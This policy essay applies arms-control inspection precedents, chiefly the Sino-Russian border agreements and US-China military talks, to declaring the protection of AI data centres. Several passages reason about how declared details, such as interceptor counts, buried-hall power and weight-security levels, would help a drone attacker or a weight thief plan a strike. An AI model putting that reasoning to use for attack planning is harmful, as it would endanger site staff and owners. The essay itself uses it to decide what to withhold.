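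The Shanghai agreement's rules on exercises are looser than the Vienna Document's on notice but tighter on size. A government must give ten days' notice of an exercise in the zone with more than 25,000 troops, whereas the Vienna Document requires 42 days' notice from 9,000. Under the Shanghai agreement, notice at 9,000 is voluntary unless the troops come from outside the zone, and governments must invite observers only at 35,000. The agreement also caps exercises at 40,000 troops on the eastern stretch of the Russian border and 4,000 everywhere else, while the Vienna Document sets no cap. Neither side may station new units within ten kilometres of the border, except border guards.

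If one side is worried by something it sees, it can ask the other side for an explanation. The other side must reply within seven days, or two in an emergency. It may then invite the worried side to visit, but does not have to.

The Moscow agreement added limits on forces in the border zone. *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, lists a limit of 3,900 tanks for the four former Soviet states together and the same for China. Each side may also keep up to 130,400 soldiers in the zone, not counting border guards.

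At the time, the Jamestown Foundation's *Presidents Sign Border Agreement* (1997) noted that governments had published few details. A Kazakh legal website has since posted the agreement and its protocols in a poor English translation (zakonpravo.kz's *The ratification of the agreement between the Republic of Kazakhstan*). The inspection protocol resembles the CFE one so closely that its drafters must have worked from the European text. It has the same two-metre rule for doors and containers, the same sensitive points and the same right to look into hardened aircraft shelters. Most of the differences favour the host.

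| Rule | Moscow agreement, 1997 | CFE Treaty, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the team arrives | 10 days | 36 hours |
| When the host learns which site | Apparently with the notice | After the team has landed |
| Longest stay at one site | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Yearly quota | Four inspections for each side | 15 per cent of a state's listed units |
| Largest area for a challenge inspection | 16 square kilometres | 65 square kilometres |

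China has signed rules for looking inside structures built to survive bombing, although it has never agreed to open an AI site. The ten days' notice would be a weakness at the example campus, at least for anything the owner can move or refill before inspectors arrive.

### What the inspections have shown

According to China Military Online's *China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan co-organize first round of border disarmament compliance* (2026), the two sides hold four rounds of inspections a year and inspect each other once in each round. In 2026 two rounds took place on the eastern Russian border, one on the Kazakh border and one on the Kyrgyz border.

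*中哈吉俄塔共同组织年度首轮边境裁军履约视察* (Du and Chu, 2026), an article in China's army newspaper, describes the first round. The foreign team spent three days with a unit of border patrol boats, where it heard a briefing on the unit's location, layout and staffing, toured the stores and barracks, and signed a report. Nine Chinese inspectors then crossed into Russia and visited an air-defence missile brigade at Birobidzhan, where they found the weapons, staffing and positions in line with the agreements. The Birobidzhan visit is a useful precedent because the same kind of unit would guard the example campus, and the Vienna Document's weapon categories leave out air-defence missiles.

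By late 2017 the two sides had carried out more than 140 inspections, according to Xinhua's *China completes border disarmament inspections with four countries* (2017). In June 2025 the Russian embassy in Kyrgyzstan said that all five states were fully implementing both agreements and that troop levels remained below the limits (CentralasianLIGHT, *China and 4 Neigboring Countries Reaffirm Military Trust at Border Security Meeting*, 2025). The Moscow agreement was due to expire at the end of 2020 but renews automatically for five years at a time unless a party objects.

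All of this evidence comes from the parties. The Shanghai agreement forbids either side to pass the data to a third country, even after the agreement ends, so outsiders cannot compare the figures with satellite images. The published reports are all positive. *Chinese military team inspects Russia bases* (Shi, 2026) quotes TASS as saying that the Chinese team in June "praised the effectiveness of the monitoring mechanisms". American CFE inspectors recorded eight ambiguities about site boundaries in four months. China and its neighbours may have had no such disputes, or they may settle them in private. The ceilings are also easy for Russia to respect while its army is fighting in Ukraine.

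Russia has abandoned all three European instruments, but it still opens a missile brigade to Chinese officers. Its relations with China are good and the border is settled, which supports the view that transparency follows trust. The history is a little more encouraging than that view suggests, because the two countries fought on this border in 1969 and started talking about troop cuts while both still kept large armies there.

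### The Indian border

China's agreements with India do not provide for inspections. Under the 1996 agreement, whose text is on the Indian news site Rediff, a government with doubts about the other's conduct can only ask for clarification through diplomats. The two governments also acknowledged that they could not fully implement some of its provisions until they agreed where the line between their forces ran, which they never did. In June 2020 their soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley, and 20 Indian and, by China's count, four Chinese soldiers died.

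Inspectors might not have prevented that fight, because the two sides disagreed about who was entitled to be there. Like the European disputes over Crimea and Abkhazia, it suggests that the parties should agree on what counts as a site, and whose it is, before anyone relies on the notifications.

### Notices and talks between China and the United States

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 committed the American and Chinese defence ministries to regular meetings about safety at sea and in the air. It provided for no inspections and set few rules. Its first serious test came in April 2001, when an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. Diplomats resolved the crisis, and the two sides did not hold a special meeting under the agreement until months later.

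In November 2014 the two ministries signed two legally non-binding memoranda. One set out rules of behaviour for ships that meet at sea, and the ministries added rules for aircraft in 2015. The other created a voluntary system for notifying each other of major military activities. Its first annexes covered new defence policies and strategies, such as white papers, and the observation of exercises. Advance notice of a white paper does little to help a navy understand why the other side's ships have left port.

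Missile launches would have been a more useful subject. China has had a launch notification treaty with Russia since 2009 but has none with the United States. In September 2024, it gave the United States some warning before firing an unarmed long-range missile into the Pacific. The Pentagon called the warning a step in the right direction. It was much better than no warning, but China had no obligation to notify the United States of later launches.

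The talks have been less reliable than the border inspections. China suspended military contacts in 2008 and again in 2010 over American arms sales to Taiwan. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of defence talks, including the maritime meetings. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon the following February, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and China declined. The maritime meetings resumed in April 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts.

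A gap in China's military contacts is not always a political signal. *From Pandemic to Purges* (Saunders and King, 2026) tracks the Chinese army's meetings, exercises and port calls with all countries and documents a steep fall during the pandemic. But China deliberately cancelled talks with the United States in 2022. It treats such talks as a favour it can withdraw to show displeasure, while the United States regards them as a safety measure that matters most when relations are bad. Chinese officers also object that safety rules make it more comfortable for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China's coast, which China wants them to stop doing. They could similarly object that if the United States explained its bunkers in an AI declaration, it would make its lead easier for others to accept without giving any of it up.

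### Why China says openness costs the weaker side more

China's usual argument for limiting transparency comes from nuclear weapons. Li Bin, an arms-control scholar at Tsinghua University, set it out in *China and Nuclear Transparency* (2003). A country with a small arsenal deters attack partly by keeping the number and location of its weapons vague, because an attacker cannot be sure of destroying them all. Publishing exact figures would remove that protection, whereas a country with thousands of warheads would lose very little by doing so. Chinese diplomats have therefore insisted that each state should decide how open to be based on its own security. In 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said that China would gladly join nuclear talks with Washington and Moscow if the Americans first reduced their arsenal to China's level.

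The border agreements are consistent with this position. Xia Libao, a member of the Chinese inspection team quoted by Sputnik, listed "equal security" first among China's principles for the inspections. The ceilings are identical for both sides, and the geography favours China. A strip 100 kilometres deep on the Russian side includes Khabarovsk, Vladivostok and long stretches of the Trans-Siberian Railway, so the agreement needed special rules for the areas around the two cities. On the Chinese side the strip is mostly provincial, and Beijing is far outside it. China accepted inspections that exposed it no more than they exposed its neighbour, and probably less.

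The standard argument against vagueness is that it makes others assume the worst. In the summer of 2021, American researchers using commercial satellite images found two missile fields under construction in western China, with more than 200 silos in total. China had not announced the silos and did not explain them. Some commentators in China suggested that the first field was a wind farm. Within weeks, the admiral in charge of American nuclear forces described "a strategic breakout by China". A notice of construction would have let China give its own account first, though it would not have made the silos welcome.

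A second reply is that vagueness protects only what a state can hide. A state can hide mobile missiles in tunnels, but a data centre stays in one place beside its substation, and researchers used satellite images to follow the construction of Huawei's Horinger campus. Silence about such a site mainly conceals what satellites cannot see, such as the share of chips under concrete.

The argument does hold for undeclared sites. If American planners know of ten large Chinese AI sites and suspect there may be more, they cannot be confident that attacking those ten would stop a Chinese project. A complete list would remove that doubt.

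### Fair terms when one side has far more computers

The United States has far more AI computing capacity than China. Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger campus, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. American export controls, which restrict sales of the best chips to China, help maintain this gap. Chinese negotiators would surely raise these controls, and might ask why they should describe their defences to a government that is trying to hold them back.

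Suppose the United States declares 40 AI sites and China declares ten. Under the Moscow formula, each side would accept four inspections a year, which would expose 40 per cent of the Chinese sites but only 10 per cent of the American ones. A percentage quota looks fairer. At 20 per cent, the United States would accept eight inspections and China two.

But the percentage quota makes cheating easier for the smaller side. If each state made false declarations at a fifth of its sites, eight random inspections would have an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one of the eight false American declarations, while two inspections would have only a 38 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two false Chinese ones. To match the American figure, inspectors would have to visit six of China's ten sites every year.

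China's complaint is therefore partly a matter of arithmetic, because a country with a small programme has to show a larger share of it to be equally convincing. No quota can remove that difference, but the parties could reduce it by using satellite images to choose which sites to inspect, instead of choosing at random. This is easier when there are only ten sites to watch.

They could also compensate China in other ways. The United States could accept eight inspections and China four, and the American declaration could come first. China would gain mostly information about protection, such as how many chips are under concrete or how long a site can run without the grid, because the campuses themselves are not secret.

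China would probably require the secrecy rule in the Shanghai agreement. The rule would also suit American companies, which would not want a competitor to see their site diagrams. The drawback is that other governments and the public would have to trust two rivals' account of each other. The Gulf states, for example, would learn nothing about either side.

China also has experience of inspections at private industrial sites. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons have visited Chinese chemical plants many times under a convention that applies equally to every member. These visits may be a better precedent for inspecting an AI company's campus than inspections of border garrisons. But the chemical weapons inspectors work for an international body, whereas an AI scheme between China and its rival the United States would send American officials.

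### The AI talks of 2026

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step dealt with AI sites.

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that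 humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such commitment in the written statements.

Nothing announced so far covers the security of data centres, whether that means attacking them, hardening them or telling the other side about either. The incident channel comes closest. If it can carry questions as well as reports, Washington could use it to ask about an unexplained excavation, and Beijing to ask why a missile battery had appeared beside a campus in Texas. Replies could follow the deadlines China has already accepted in the Shanghai agreement, which are seven days for an ordinary question and two for an urgent one.

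A channel like that would be most useful during a crisis over Taiwan, but China has cut off military talks during such crises in the past. Housing the channel in civilian ministries might help, since China mainly cancelled defence contacts in 2022. But China suspended climate talks in the same announcement, so a civilian channel could also be suspended.

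## What a declaration of protection gives away to an attacker

China's argument that openness hurts the weaker side more is one version of a wider objection to declaring protection at all. A government loses little by telling a rival how many tanks it has, because the rival would still have to defeat them. But a list of the fences, launchers and buried halls at an AI site would show a thief or a missile planner where to go and what to defeat.

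The objection depends on four premises:

- A declaration has to be specific to reassure anyone.
- Specific facts about protection help an attacker more than specific facts about weapons do.
- The government that receives the declaration may attack, or may fail to keep it from somebody who will.
- The attacker could not easily have learned the same facts elsewhere.

The claim that information about protection is more sensitive than information about weapons is mostly right. Tanks move, so a count in January does little to help anyone hit them in June. An AI campus stays where it is, and an attacker who knows how many interceptors guard it can work out how many drones to send. Suppose the example campus has four launchers with eight interceptors each, and the crews fire two at every drone. The launchers would be empty after 16 drones, so an attacker would know to send more than that, perhaps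 20.

The harm also depends on who the attacker is. A rival state with its own satellites would learn less from a declaration than a militia with cheap drones or a criminal gang that wants to steal model weights, but the militia and the gang would see it only if it leaked. The other two premises, that a declaration must be specific and that its contents are otherwise unavailable, hold for only some protective measures.

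### Enough openness to catch a cheat

Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this problem mathematically in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. One state could arm in secret, and another wants to know whether it is doing so. The watching state must have a good enough chance of catching a cheat, but it must not learn so much that it would do better to attack, or to build more weapons itself, than to keep the agreement. If catching a cheat takes more openness than the watched state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, however much both sides would save.

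Leaving out the model's discount on future gains, the watching state's chance of detecting a secret effort in any one period, τ, must satisfy:

λ + τ(1 − λ) ≥ (λG − k) ÷ S

Here λ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds within the period, and k is the cost of trying. G is what the cheat gains from success, compared with its position if the other side catches and punishes it. S is what the two states together save by keeping the agreement. In an invented example where λ is 10 per cent, k is 1 and S is 10, the watching state has to detect a secret effort 33 per cent of the time if G is 50, and 89 per cent of the time if G is 100. A successful breakout could be worth an enormous amount, so an agreement that limited AI might need almost certain detection.

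A scheme that only asks for declarations can manage with less verification than one that sets limits, because a rival only has to check whether the declarations are true. It exposes just as much to an attacker, though, since a radar's position is equally useful whether the owner disclosed it under a treaty limit or as a confidence-building measure.

Iraq is the most troubling of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing some inspections. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them, and anyone who saw their security could help defeat it. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. An AI company that refused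 to discuss its security could be misread in the same way, since the people best able to explain that security are the ones guarding the model weights.

When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. The final treaty gave inspectors access to one production plant, where a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type. The sensor revealed nothing about the design of the permitted missiles made there.

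Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that if openness did not affect security, states would always reach a deal. The CFE Treaty is hard to reconcile with this claim, because its members accepted inspections for 15 years and then fell out over garrisons in Moldova and Georgia. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before it matters whether they can share information safely. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's own 2026 book also considers politics, and argues that the uncertainty created by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

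### Where AI sites fall among dual-use technologies

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why some technologies are easier to control than others. They code 24 weapons technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The second property matters because inspectors who look at something widespread will also learn about much else.

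Long-range missiles in the 1970s were easy to recognise and had few uses, so states could limit them. Nuclear plants look alike whether they serve power stations or bombs, but they are separate from other industries, so states could tolerate intrusive inspections. Aircraft and warships are easy to recognise but have many uses, so agreements relied on restricted inspections or on each side's own intelligence. Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites are hard to tell apart from civilian versions and are used everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and predict that AI will fall into it, because only the inner workings of an AI system might show whether its use is military.

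That prediction is about AI systems, but most of the measures around an AI site are older technologies. Vaynman and Volpe group air defence with aircraft and warships, which suggests that a rival could count launchers but should not expect to examine the radars. Fuel tanks are easy to recognise and reveal little else. Isolated networks probably do belong in the dead zone, because inspecting them closely enough to learn anything would expose the models.

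A buried hall fits the scheme badly. It is easy to recognise, but it would protect a customer-service model and a decisive training run equally well. Vaynman and Volpe compare civilian with military uses, but a rival of the example campus wants to tell ordinary caution from preparation for breakout, and both of those can be entirely civilian.

West Germany's experience is the best historical argument for accepting some exposure. In 1967, West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would use the planned nuclear non-proliferation treaty to steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack. The comparison with AI sites has limits, because those inspectors would work for an international agency and learn little about West Germany's other forces.

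### What a coarser statement can withhold

An owner can often reassure a rival without full details by giving a yes-or-no answer, a range such as "less than a quarter", or a date. The table applies this to the example campus.

| Measure | What a rival needs to know | What full details would give an attacker | Coarser statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fences and guards | That the guards are an ordinary security force | Numbers, shifts and gaps in the fence | Whether soldiers are stationed inside the fence (yes or no) |
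| 2. Air defence | Whether it could stop a limited strike | Number of interceptors, blind spots | A band: one to eight launchers |
| 3. Buried hall | How much of the computing it protects | Roof thickness, position of doors and cooling pipes | A band: under a quarter of the campus's power |
| 4. Power without the grid | Whether the chips could run for as long as a breakout takes | How long to keep the grid down | A band in days |
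| 5. Isolated networks | Whether quiet sabotage is still possible | Which defences to beat and whom to bribe | None that works well |

The number of guards is the easiest detail to decide on. The sample declaration listed 300, which would help a raiding party and does nothing to reassure a rival, so the owner should leave the number out.

For air defence, declaring a band makes an attack harder to plan. If the campus might have eight launchers, the attacker has to plan for 64 interceptors and send more than 32 drones. A state with good satellites could count the launchers anyway, so the band mainly protects against weaker attackers. Dates are riskier to declare. If the owner says when a borrowed battery will leave, as suggested earlier, an attacker learns when the site will be less well defended. Giving only a latest date, such as "within 60 days", would hide the exact day but still expose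 a broken promise.

The band for the buried hall is useful only if somebody can check it. Inspectors who walk round the transformers and cooling equipment, as proposed for a CFE-style visit, would also learn which equipment to bomb. A jointly built meter could instead report only whether the hall draws less than 250 megawatts, just as the missile sensor gave a single answer. The agreement would have to fix that question in advance, because ten yes-or-no answers, each halving the range, could narrow a figure between zero and 1,000 megawatts to within about one megawatt.

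Declaring independent power in bands can hide important differences between sites. If the bands were "under a week", "a week to a month" and "over a month", a campus with eight days of fuel and one with 30 would fall in the same band, although only the second could run through a three-week breakout. The fuel tanks are visible from above, so the owner may as well declare the number of days.

Even a rough declaration of how well a site's isolated networks are protected would help an attacker. The obvious scale to use is RAND's for protecting model weights, which runs from SL1 to SL5, where SL5 is meant to withstand the most capable states. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company had reached SL3, the level that would probably stop criminal syndicates. In 2026 IFP still considered AI companies unable to prevent well-resourced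 states from stealing their weights. Declaring a low level would attract thieves, while declaring SL5 would tell rivals that they could no longer quietly sabotage the site. Even a promise to reach SL4 by a certain date would give thieves a deadline. Britain refused arms inspections between the world wars for a similar reason. The head of its navy ministry worried that they would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard".

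The same difficulty affects the other measures to some extent, if the rival thinks as Hendrycks and his co-authors do. They want states to be able to stop each other's AI projects, so a rival who agrees with them is reassured by a site's weaknesses. Declaring that less than a quarter of a site is under concrete, for example, reassures the rival because it could destroy the rest. A band cannot avoid revealing such weaknesses, but it can withhold details such as where the doors are, which an attacker needs and a worried government does not. An owner that cannot accept rivals knowing its weaknesses even in general terms should stay out of the scheme.

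### Satellites already show most of it

The usual reply is that satellites already reveal most large AI sites, as they did Huawei's campus at Horinger, so a major power would learn very little from a list of co-ordinates.

A declaration gives an attacker the least new information about the newest and largest campuses. At other sites, it can reveal what a building is used for. An attacker who can see 30 of a cloud company's data centres may not know which hold AI chips until the owner says so.

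The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree a freeze on missiles in 1964 but limited them in the early 1970s, and scholars disagree about why. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962 but could not tell them apart from the missile programme. They argue that agreement became possible when the Soviets put their missiles in underground silos and kept launching space rockets from open pads, so the two could be told apart. If they are right, sharper images will help analysts find a buried AI hall but not work out what it is for, which makes the owner's explanation more useful.

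Declaring a site's address tells a rival little if it already knows where the site is, but it does let the rival check whether the owner is being honest. An owner could therefore give exact figures for facts that satellites can see, such as location, total power and fuel, and ranges for those they cannot. If a rival found a false entry among the visible facts, it would have reason to doubt the ranges too.

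### Secrecy in proposals for AI verification

Three proposals for verifying AI agreements cover secrecy in some detail, but they mainly address how states use AI chips rather than how states guard them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that states report their AI chips and the data centres that hold them. International inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Later, chips might prove where they are by how quickly they respond to servers around the world, which could reveal only their general location. To check what the chips were doing, a verifier would re-run parts of the work in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak it. The proposal's three main goals are to locate chips, rule out large training runs and authenticate tests of models, so a state would not have to declare its guards or concrete.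 The paper treats security only as an aid to inspectors, who could monitor every use of a model by watching one building if security kept the model's weights inside it. Under an agreement like this, the strict controls at the example campus would be a reason for confidence.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that organisations declare any computing clusters with thousands of high-end AI chips, and what they use them for. The declarations would include model weights, data and code, but the verifier, which could be a government or a third party, could not keep any of it. In one design, the verifier supplies and secures the computers in an inner room. The owner controls the room around it and lets out only a small result, such as "compliant".

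They admit in a footnote that an adversary could use a list of data centres to choose military targets. They reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same risk, and that deterrence and shielding could reduce it. The comparison is a little too reassuring, because a nuclear power that lost some of its bases could still strike back from the rest, whereas an AI campus poses no such threat to an attacker. Shielding might also alarm a rival, so a state that listed its sites and then buried them for protection would need to explain why it was building underground.

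The proposal does not cover a company's general cybersecurity, but it does suggest that whistleblower programmes could reveal whether most employees follow rules that affect their daily work. To check that the networks at the example campus are isolated, inspectors could ask staff whether they can reach the internet from the training network. The answers would be weak evidence, but better than none, and the inspectors would not have to touch a computer.

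Scher and colleagues propose something much more intrusive, because they aim to stop states from building superintelligence. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuing physical access until tamper-resistant features on the chips could take over part of their work. The United States and China would lead the governing council and support each other's independent checks. Scher and colleagues accept that verification may leak sensitive information, and consider the risk worthwhile. Protection is not among the proposal's main elements, but the coalition could disrupt a forbidden project if necessary. A member that put its data halls under concrete would make such disruption harder, and the other members would surely want an explanation.

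Much of the technology for keeping models secret during inspections does not exist yet, but declarations about launchers and fuel tanks can be made without it. IFP lists "AI inspectors", trusted AI systems that would examine sensitive material, give a minimal answer and then wipe their memories. IFP says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on this kind of technical verification.

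### Sites that companies own

European governments declared their own armies, but most American AI sites belong to companies. Coe and Vaynman would expect this to help, because they argue that inspections are less dangerous at civilian sites in countries with a free press, since these sites hold few state secrets and outsiders already know a good deal about them. This is only partly true of AI campuses, because the company's own secrets are among the most valuable in the world and a campus may also have military customers. During the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, and AI companies would probably press harder.

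To limit what the rival learns, the company would report its protective measures in full to its own government, which would pass on a coarse version. When Belfield wrote, the United States already required developers to tell the government how they protected large training runs, physically and against hacking, but President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025. Belfield also suggests, as an incentive, letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they comply. That would work best in the United States and allied countries, where governments control who may buy the best chips.

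Under this arrangement, the rival has to trust another government's summary of a private company's report. Sealed declarations could reduce this problem. The government would combine each full entry with a long random number and run both through a hash function, a standard cryptographic tool that produces a short digital fingerprint. It would give the rival only the fingerprint. If a dispute arose over the buried hall two years later, the government could reveal that one entry and its random number, and the rival could check that they produced the same fingerprint. Without the random number, the rival could work out the entry early by hashing every likely figure until one matched. The government could still seal a false entry, but it could not change the entry later to fit what inspectors find.

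The company might also object to appearing on the register. After Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres, an official register of AI sites could raise insurance costs and frighten customers. Governments could keep the register confidential, as the Shanghai agreement requires for border data, but it could still leak.

### Sites that nobody declares

Baker and colleagues observe that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to detect. Careful inspections of 40 declared campuses could therefore lead such a state to build a 41st in secret.

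Secrecy can also be an ordinary protective measure. A state might want a reserve site in an unknown place for the same reason that it puts a data hall underground, and it would refuse to sign an agreement that required a complete list of sites. One compromise would be a ceiling on hidden capacity. The state might declare, for example, that no more than 2 per cent of its AI computing is at undisclosed locations.

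Checking a ceiling like that would require counting the country's chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends prioritizing chip tracking over searching for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips and developers may learn to spread one training run over many places. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from the factory until their owners destroy them.

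The chip count would have to be very accurate. Forty one-gigawatt campuses draw 40 gigawatts, so a 5 per cent error in the count could hide two campuses, and an error of half a per cent could hide 200 megawatts, as much as the buried hall in the earlier example. A 2 per cent ceiling would therefore mean little unless the count was accurate to well within 2 per cent, and that accuracy seems unlikely for a country that makes its own chips or smuggles them in.

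Other evidence would have to come from intelligence agencies and insiders. IFP recommends that American agencies look for unreported data centres using satellites, infrared sensors and information on chip supply, much as they already track nuclear material to support international inspectors. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, any of whom might talk. AI systems may take over much of the development work, but a secret hall would still need construction crews. An owner who built under water to avoid satellites would have to hire one of the few companies with experience of doing so.

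If a government finds a hidden site and says how it knows, the other side will learn what that government's satellites or informants can see and will hide the next site better. The government could protect its source by asking about several areas at once when it suspects only one.
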